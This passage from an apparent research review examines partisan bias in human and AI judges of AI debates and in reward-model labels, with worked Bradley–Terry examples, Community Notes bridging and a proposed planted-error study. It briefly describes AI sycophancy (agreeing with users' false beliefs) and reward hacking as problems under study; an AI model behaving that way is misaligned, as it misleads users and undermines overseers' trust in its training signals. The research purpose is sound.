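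Comparing the two belief groups avoids this problem, because it doesn't sort sessions by the judge's first answer. Added together, the published figures show that sceptics rejected 47 per cent of the wrong consultants and mainstream judges rejected 29 per cent. Sceptics also rejected slightly more of the correct ones, 18 per cent compared with 14. They may have been warier of anything an AI told them, like the people with a low opinion of AI who checked emissions figures. To find out whether they were warier of one side, we would need to know which wrong consultants were arguing for something sceptics already believed.

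### Judges who begin with a wrong belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have built supersonic aircraft or that they have not. They then chose between two specific statements, each fitting one of those beliefs, such as that the US banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded research into them and decided they weren't viable.

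In the basic debate experiment, 92 people each read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose between the specific statements again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). Among 80 people who questioned a consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, although average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The debate group had started ten points lower, so it had more wrong answers to correct.

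The results for the debate group differed according to what people had believed about the general topic:

| General belief | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (47 people) | 61.7% | 70.2% | 6 of 18 | 2 of 29 |
| Wrong (45 people) | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 of 36 | 2 of 9 |

Here the gap between the groups shrank from 41.7 to 25.8 points. This could be chance, because the narrowing is only about 1.6 times its standard error and neither group's improvement was significant by itself. Debate corrected about a third of the wrong answers in each group. The people with the wrong general belief gained more because they started with twice as many wrong answers, and there is no sign that they were more or less open to the arguments than the other group.

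This result is more encouraging than that of the COVID-19 study, where the gap stayed the same, but these participants had less reason to defend their beliefs, since few people care whether supersonic aircraft exist. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar topics on which beliefs would be weak. Their experiment therefore tests mainly whether debate can correct an honest mistake, and much less whether it can overcome motivated reasoning.

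Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several judges might reduce the effect of what any one of them wants to believe. Carro and colleagues tried this by sorting people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counting their votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debates to 62.5 per cent afterwards, but it still depended heavily on which general belief most of the group had started with. The vote was right 83.3 per cent of the time where most had started with the correct belief, and 41.7 per cent where most had started with the wrong one.

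Replacing people with AI judges could widen the gap. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent when the researchers instructed it to hold the correct general belief, but lowered it from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent when they instructed it to hold the wrong one. The effect depends on the model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro with the wrong belief improved from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. These judges may have been playing the role in their instructions, which also told them to change their minds if the arguments were good enough.

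The choice of judge matters in practice because developers can use debate verdicts as training rewards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) did this with AI judges and reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring instead of doing the task well. One of its prompts tells the judge to ignore persuasive language.

### Knowing which answer the model chose

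The judges in these experiments watched models defend assigned answers, so they had no reason to think either answer was the model's own. In practice, a judge may know or guess what the model answered. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) warn in *Confirmation bias* that this can sway the judge before a debate begins, which they call an implicit consultancy effect. Someone who trusts ChatGPT might similarly side with whichever debater defends ChatGPT's answer.

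In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, then discussed them with a language model and answered again. They knew the model was usually right, and its own answers were correct on three of the four questions. Before the discussion, half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which resembled a one-round debate and also prompted them to consider the opposite.

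Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. People who read them were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for those who didn't, while the model alone would have scored 75 per cent. But those who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer, and they were more accurate when it was wrong (p < 0.001). The researchers hadn't planned this last analysis, so it needs repeating, but it is the most direct evidence in these studies that hearing both sides can make people less lenient towards a source they trust. The evidence covers only people who trust the source, because the researchers did not compare people who trusted AI with people who distrusted it.

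In the second experiment, 106 people read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with its reasons, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. By the end they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even among participants who could earn $15 for every correct answer. Half also received a checklist written by GPT-4, but it didn't make them more accurate.

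Trusting GPT-4 was reasonable up to a point, since it was right 75 per cent of the time. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people went wrong by becoming more confident in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. Suppose a wrong answer contains five true statements and one false one. A rater who looks up three of the true ones will feel reassured, while an opponent in a debate has a strong incentive to point out the false one. Nobody in this experiment saw an opposing argument, so the results don't show whether one would have helped.

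### Which errors did each camp notice?

A partisan judge can still pick the right winner. If the model arguing for rent control is right, a supporter of rent control will choose it even if she has excused every mistake it made. None of the debate studies asked judges to list the errors they noticed in each model's statements, so none measured partisan asymmetry. There is fairly good evidence that debate raises average accuracy, at least for people with weak or mixed prior beliefs. The only evidence on whether it brings opposing camps closer together is that one gap between them narrowed, possibly by chance, and another didn't change.

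*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* separates judges' mistakes into accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. Accepting wrong answers made up at least 70 per cent of the errors in 14 of 20 combinations of task, models and format. Rahman and colleagues could use their existing data to count both kinds of error for each camp, separating the claims by which camp they suited. This could show whether sceptics were easier to fool when a model argued for something they already believed.

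Measuring which errors people notice would take a new experiment. Researchers could plant the same number of mistakes in both models' statements and have each model point out a random half of the other's. Judges from both camps would then highlight every error they found and rate how serious it was. If the camps differed only on the mistakes that the opposing model hadn't mentioned, debate would be helping people notice errors they would otherwise miss. If they still differed on the mistakes it had mentioned, they would be judging the same errors differently.

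Raters on both sides would have to read the same debates, since one side may really argue worse. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already leaned towards. The experiment should also include debates between rival companies' models, with and without the models' names. The COVID-19 study used GPT-4o for both debaters and the 2026 study used Claude Opus 4.5 for both, so judges could favour a position but could not favour one company's model over another's.

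## What one-sided labels do to a reward model, and how to find and correct them

Partisan labels affect a chatbot through the scores a reward model learns from them. To estimate how much, we can add a side term to the Bradley–Terry formula. Let Δ be A's score minus B's score as impartial raters would set it, and let β be the strength of a supporter's loyalty:

P(A's supporter chooses A) = σ(Δ + β)

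P(B's supporter chooses A) = σ(Δ − β)

Loyalty works like a bonus of β points for the favourite's answer.

### When a balanced panel is enough

Suppose B's answer is better by half a point (Δ = −0.5) and loyalty adds one point to a rater's preference for their own side (β = 1). Impartial raters would choose A 38 per cent of the time. A's supporters choose it 62 per cent of the time and B's supporters 18 per cent, so a balanced panel chooses it 40 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on these labels without data on raters' sides would estimate the gap as −0.40 instead of −0.5.

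If loyalty is equally strong on both sides, the balanced panel always ranks the better answer first, but the measured lead shrinks as loyalty grows. With β = 3, B's half-point lead is measured as 0.09. Collecting more labels makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the bias.

An unbalanced panel can rank the worse answer first. If 80 per cent of the raters support A, the panel chooses A 53 per cent of the time, even though A's answer is worse. The ranking reverses when A's supporters make up more than about 72 per cent of the panel.

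A developer who knows each rater's side can recover the true gap by converting each camp's votes into a score gap and averaging the two. In the example, the camps' gaps of 0.5 and −1.5 average to −0.5, which is the true gap. This works for any mix of raters, but only if both camps are equally loyal.

If only A's supporters are partisan, B's supporters choose A 38 per cent of the time, as impartial raters would, while A's supporters still choose it 62 per cent of the time. A balanced panel then splits evenly, even though B is the better answer. Any stronger loyalty would make A win, because when only one camp is partisan, a balanced panel picks the worse answer if β is more than twice the true gap.

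The 1954 football study has the same problem. A balanced panel of its students would report 7.05 fouls against Dartmouth and 4.3 against Princeton, a difference of 2.75. The panel would report these figures whichever group was right, but an impartial count could be very different:

| Who was partisan | Dartmouth's fouls minus Princeton's in an impartial count |
|---|---|
| Only the Princeton students | −0.1 |
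| Both groups equally | 2.75 |
| Only the Dartmouth students | 5.6 |

The outcome also depends on which other answers the raters compare. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when raters differ in ways the data don't record, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats each of the others.

For example, suppose 55 per cent of raters always prefer model A's answer to any of model B's, and the rest do the opposite. A's answer beats B's in a direct vote. The developer then adds a second answer from B that every rater considers worse than B's first. B's first answer now wins 45 per cent of its comparisons with A's answer and all of its comparisons with B's second, an average of 72.5 per cent. A's answer still averages 55 per cent, so B's first answer gets the highest score, even though no rater has changed her mind.

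### How training magnifies a small lead

A vote of 53 to 47 can become a much larger lead in the finished chatbot. An idealised version of the last training stage multiplies the odds of giving answer A instead of B by e^(k × score gap), where k measures how strongly training favours high scores. The table applies this, with invented values of k, to a chatbot that starts out giving each answer half the time.

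| Raters | Score gap | Gives A when k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | −0.50 | 38% | 8% | 1% |
| Balanced panel of partisans | −0.40 | 40% | 12% | 2% |
| 80% A's supporters | +0.14 | 53% | 67% | 80% |

When the camps are equally loyal, the balanced panel only slows the chatbot's progress towards the better answer. Stronger training on the unbalanced panel's labels makes the chatbot worse.

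A real chatbot can give countless answers, so a more useful question is whether training makes some trait more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, answered this for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Let g be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be the answer's score. Training makes the trait more common exactly when

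Cov(g, e^(kr)) > 0

The covariance is taken over the answers the chatbot would have given before this training. For the trait to spread, answers with it must have a higher average e^(kr) than answers without it, and e^(kr) gives extra weight to the highest scores. If training is gentle, they only need a higher average score. If training is strong, a few very high-scoring answers can spread the trait even when answers with it score lower on average. The effect is small if the chatbot almost always or almost never showed the trait beforehand.

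Shapira and colleagues also worked out which labels produce such a score advantage. For each pair in which only one answer has the trait, they take the log-odds that raters choose that answer, then average across pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, a positive average means the trait earns a higher score.

Counting votes can give the wrong result. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, 60 per cent of raters choose the answer with the trait, but in the tenth only 1 per cent do. The trait wins 54 per cent of all votes, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours answers without it.

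Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The replies that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others.

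This is good evidence that selecting for high scores strengthens whatever tilt a reward model already has. It doesn't show that raters caused the tilt, because the researchers didn't vary who labelled the training data.

### Partisan tilt and agreement with the user

A sycophantic chatbot takes the user's side on rent control, while a partisan chatbot takes the same side with everyone. To test which behaviour a reward model favours, a developer can ask the same question as a supporter and as an opponent of rent control, and compare how the model scores the same two answers, one for rent control and one against, in each case.

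Suppose a reward model scores the answer for rent control 0.8 higher than the answer against it when the user is a supporter, and 0.2 lower when the user is an opponent. Half the difference between 0.8 and −0.2 is 0.5, which measures how much the model rewards agreement with the user. Their average is 0.3, which measures the answer's advantage regardless of the user's side. That advantage could come from partisan raters or from better arguments, so it doesn't prove bias.

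Partisan raters could also produce a sycophantic chatbot. In some projects, the person who writes a prompt also labels the answers. A supporter of rent control then writes prompts that show her opinion and rewards answers that support it, and an opponent does the same for the other side. A balanced panel of such raters might teach the reward model to favour answers that agree with whoever is asking. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters who label answers to their own prompts produce more sycophancy than raters who label answers to other people's, but they haven't tested this.

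They also propose a correction that subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop such agreement from rising above its level before training. A developer could also penalise one-sided answers this way, but would need a reliable way to detect them. The penalty would only stop the lean from growing, so a chatbot that already leaned left could go on leaning left.

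### A separate term for each rater

Instead of sorting raters into camps, a developer can estimate how much each one favours model A:

P(rater *u* chooses A) = σ(Δ + *b*ᵤ)

A rater with a positive *b* favours A, and one with a negative *b* favours B. The term applies only when a rater compares an answer from A with one from B, not when both answers come from the same model.

This formula can show how raters' biases differ, but not whether A is better or just more popular, because adding 1 to every rater's *b* and subtracting 1 from A's true lead leaves the predicted votes unchanged. The developer therefore needs another assumption, such as that the raters' biases average zero. On the panel with 80 per cent A supporters, the biases average +0.6. Assuming that they average zero would change Δ from −0.5 to +0.1, so the worse answer would still win.

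The developer also needs to know which labels came from the same person. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the available datasets don't reliably include rater IDs. Without them, the developer can't tell whether a 40 per cent vote for A came from two loyal camps or from impartial raters who see a gap of −0.40. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices can't reveal the mix of preferences among differing raters, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers.

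The developer can measure each camp's bias using pairs of answers whose quality is known. Suppose the developer prepares answers from A and B that are equally good, with the same number of planted errors. A's supporters choose A's answer 73 per cent of the time, which implies a bias of 1, and B's supporters choose it half the time, which implies no bias. On the earlier pair, A's supporters chose A 62 per cent of the time, a gap of 0.5, and B's supporters chose it 38 per cent of the time, a gap of −0.5. Subtracting the A supporters' bias of 1 from their gap gives −0.5, which is the correct value, and the B supporters' gap needs no correction.

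This assumes that raters are as biased on the prepared pairs as on ordinary ones. It is also much easier to prepare two answers with equally serious factual errors than two answers that are equally respectful.

### Rewarding approval from both sides

Bridging methods reward answers that people with opposing views both like. The best-known example is Community Notes, the current name of Twitter's Birdwatch programme. Its main algorithm chooses which users' notes to publish, roughly as follows:

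1. Users rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
2. The algorithm predicts each rating as μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ. Here μ is the general level of ratings, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of opinion, and their product is positive when both are on the same side.
3. It chooses all these values together to make the predictions as accurate as possible, with a penalty for large values. Nobody tells it the raters' politics, so it infers their positions from who agrees with whom.
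4. It publishes a note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40, *f*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note meets some further conditions.

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that the algorithm's penalty on helpfulness is five times its penalty on the opinion terms. So when shared opinions can explain a good rating, the algorithm tends to attribute the rating to them instead of to the note's quality.

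Suppose eight raters on one side call a note helpful and two on the other side call it unhelpful. Its plain average is 0.8. If μ is 0.2, the raters are equally lenient, and the two sides' positions are +1 and −1, then *i*ₙ = 0.3 and *f*ₙ = 0.5 fit the ratings exactly, ignoring the penalties. The note fails on both measures. Five raters on each side would give the same *i*ₙ and *f*ₙ, so the algorithm can correct for an unbalanced panel.

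But it also has the balanced panel's main weakness. It scores notes by how helpful both sides find them, without measuring which side's objections are fair. If the eight raters judged the note fairly and the two were partisan, the note deserved a much better score.

The method would also need several raters from each side for every AI answer. The original study, *Birdwatch* (2022), averaged ten ratings per note and still described its estimates as noisy. Preference datasets with one or two raters per pair would be much harder to analyse.

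The penalty lowers the scores of notes with few ratings the most. Laprevotte calculates that it works like adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to each note. To reach a score of 0.40, a note with nine real ratings therefore needs them to average about 0.80, after adjusting for the raters' leniency and opinions. A note with 90 ratings needs an average of only 0.44. A reward model built this way could score an answer lower because few people had rated it.

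New raters cause a different problem. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) explains that the algorithm places people with few ratings near the middle of the opinion scale, so they look neutral. A devoted ChatGPT supporter could therefore have a lot of influence in her first week of labelling.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested the Community Notes algorithm on simulated raters, so they knew which notes were truly helpful. When 2,000 unpolarised raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3 per cent of the helpful notes unpublished. With more realistic data, in which most raters saw few of the notes, it left over 40 per cent of the helpful notes unpublished, even when every rater was honest. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80 per cent of those it published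 were unhelpful.

Both kinds of error increased when the simulated raters mostly rated notes from their own side, and decreased when they mostly rated notes from the other side. A developer has an advantage here because it can decide which answers each rater sees. However, the simulated raters followed the formula the algorithm assumes, and real raters may not.

### Maximum equal approval

In the PARETO study, Stray and colleagues proposed a simpler rule that doesn't require estimating a position for every rater. The developer collects several answers to a prompt and measures each camp's average approval of each answer. It then removes any answer if another has higher approval in one camp and at least equal approval in the other. It chooses the remaining answer with the smallest difference in approval between the camps. They call this the point of maximum equal approval.

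The first step prevents the rule from choosing an answer that both sides dislike equally. The two camps approved of Grok's ordinary answers at almost equal rates, but those answers passed this step on only one of the 20 issues. The balanced answer passed it on 17 issues, and the rule finally chose it on 12.

The rule needs the right camps for each issue, not just a balance of parties. It also gives the two sides equal weight, even if one is much larger.

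Unlike Community Notes, the rule doesn't adjust for how strict each camp is. Suppose one answer would get 0.70 from both camps, while another would get 0.64 from camp 1 and 0.75 from camp 2. If camp 2 rates everything 0.10 lower because it distrusts AI, its scores fall to 0.60 for the first answer and 0.65 for the second. The rule then switches to the second answer, which favours the stricter camp. In PARETO the two camps rated the balanced answers almost equally, so this may not have mattered much there.

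More seriously, the rule can favour an answer that leaves out an unwelcome fact. Suppose an accurate answer gets 0.80 from one camp and 0.50 from the other, and a vaguer one gets 0.64 and 0.62. The rule chooses the vaguer answer even though its average approval is lower. This may be reasonable for a question about values, but not for one about whether a date is correct.

Stray and colleagues accept that approval isn't truth. They expect the rule to encourage accuracy because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, but they haven't tested this. Their expectation is plausible for errors that hurt one camp's case, since that camp has a reason to look for them.

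### Errors that both sides like

The corrections differ in what they need and in how they fail when only one camp is partisan:

| Method | What the developer needs | If only one camp is partisan |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced panel | Each rater's side | The result falls between the fair camp's view and the partisan camp's |
| Rater terms | Rater IDs and many labels from each person | The result is wrong unless pairs of known quality reveal who is biased |
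| Bridging | Several ratings from both sides for each answer | A good answer may get a low score or look one-sided |
| Maximum equal approval | The camps on each issue and ratings of several answers | The choice shifts towards answers that the partisan camp likes |

All of them can reward an error that both sides like. Suppose a balanced answer contains the false housing vacancy figure from the earlier example, which supporters and opponents of rent control can both use. If both sides rate the answer highly, there is no difference between raters to correct, bridging gives it a high helpfulness score, and it scores well on equal approval. A developer can catch the mistake only by checking the figure.

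Removing unreliable raters doesn't solve the problem either. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out less consistent raters, 18.6 per cent of majority harm verdicts changed. The filter also shifted the labels towards greater harm, because the raters it removed had scored prompts about 13 points lower on a 100-point harm scale. The researchers don't know whether this would improve a reward model. A devoted partisan could also pass the filter easily by favouring the same side every time.

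### A test with planted errors

To choose between these remedies, a developer needs to know how large the asymmetry is and where it comes from. The most direct test would have supporters of two models rate answers with known errors. Researchers would record each rater's favourite model beforehand and include some raters without one.

They would then prepare answers from both models to the same prompts, check every claim and plant the same number of errors in each model's answers. Some errors should be obvious, such as wrong dates, and others harder to spot, such as a cause that the evidence doesn't support. Each error should appear in model A's answer for half of the raters and in model B's for the other half, so that neither model gets the easier mistakes. Many passages should be left correct, to identify raters who flag everything.

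Researchers would randomly assign each rater to see the models' true names, no names or swapped names. They would also randomly give half of each group plain instructions and the other half a detailed checklist. Everyone would highlight the errors they found, mark how serious each one was and choose the better answer. The software would record reading times, and raters would wait until the end to guess which model wrote each answer.

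The main estimate is the double subtraction, applied to the share of planted errors that each camp reports. The other comparisons show what causes the asymmetry and whether a remedy works:

| Comparison | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Names shown, plain instructions | The double subtraction is clearly above zero | There is partisan asymmetry in the errors raters report |
| d′ and c for each camp and model | Only c differs by side | Raters probably apply different standards, though a uniform shift in perception could look the same |
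| d′ and reading times | Raters skim their favourite's answers and have a lower d′ for them | Part of the asymmetry comes from looking less carefully |
| Names shown and hidden | The asymmetry is smaller with names hidden | Blinding works, at least partly |
| Plain and detailed instructions | The asymmetry is smaller with the checklist, and neither camp becomes less accurate | The checklist works |

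Accuracy matters because a remedy could close the gap between the two camps by making everyone miss more errors. If each camp finds 40 per cent of the errors, the gap is smaller than if one finds 60 per cent and the other 80 per cent, but the labels are worse.

Swapping the names separates the effect of the name from the effect of the text. Suppose the asymmetry is 20 percentage points with the true names and −8 with the names swapped, with each error assigned to the model that actually wrote the answer. If the two effects add, the text contributes the average of these numbers, 6 points, and the name contributes half the difference, 14 points. With names hidden, the asymmetry should then be about 6 points, and a much larger figure probably means that blinding has failed.

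Showing that a remedy works would take far more raters than finding the asymmetry. Suppose each rater judges eight planted errors in each model's answers, and the difference between the rates at which a rater reports the two models' errors has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an asymmetry of 10 points, researchers would need about 140 supporters of each model. To have the same chance of detecting a remedy that cuts it to 5 points, they would need about 1,130 supporters of each model with the remedy and the same number without it. Researchers running a small study could easily find an asymmetry and then wrongly conclude that nothing reduces it.

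Researchers could then train a reward model on the labels from each condition and test it on new pairs in which one answer has more planted errors. If the labels are partisan, the reward model should score the worse answer higher more often when the favoured model wrote it. Researchers could also correct the same labels with rater terms or bridging, train a new reward model on each corrected set, and compare how often these mistakes occur. Maximum equal approval would need separate approval ratings from each camp. Some of the planted errors should suit both camps, because only the answer key can show whether a correction rewards such errors.
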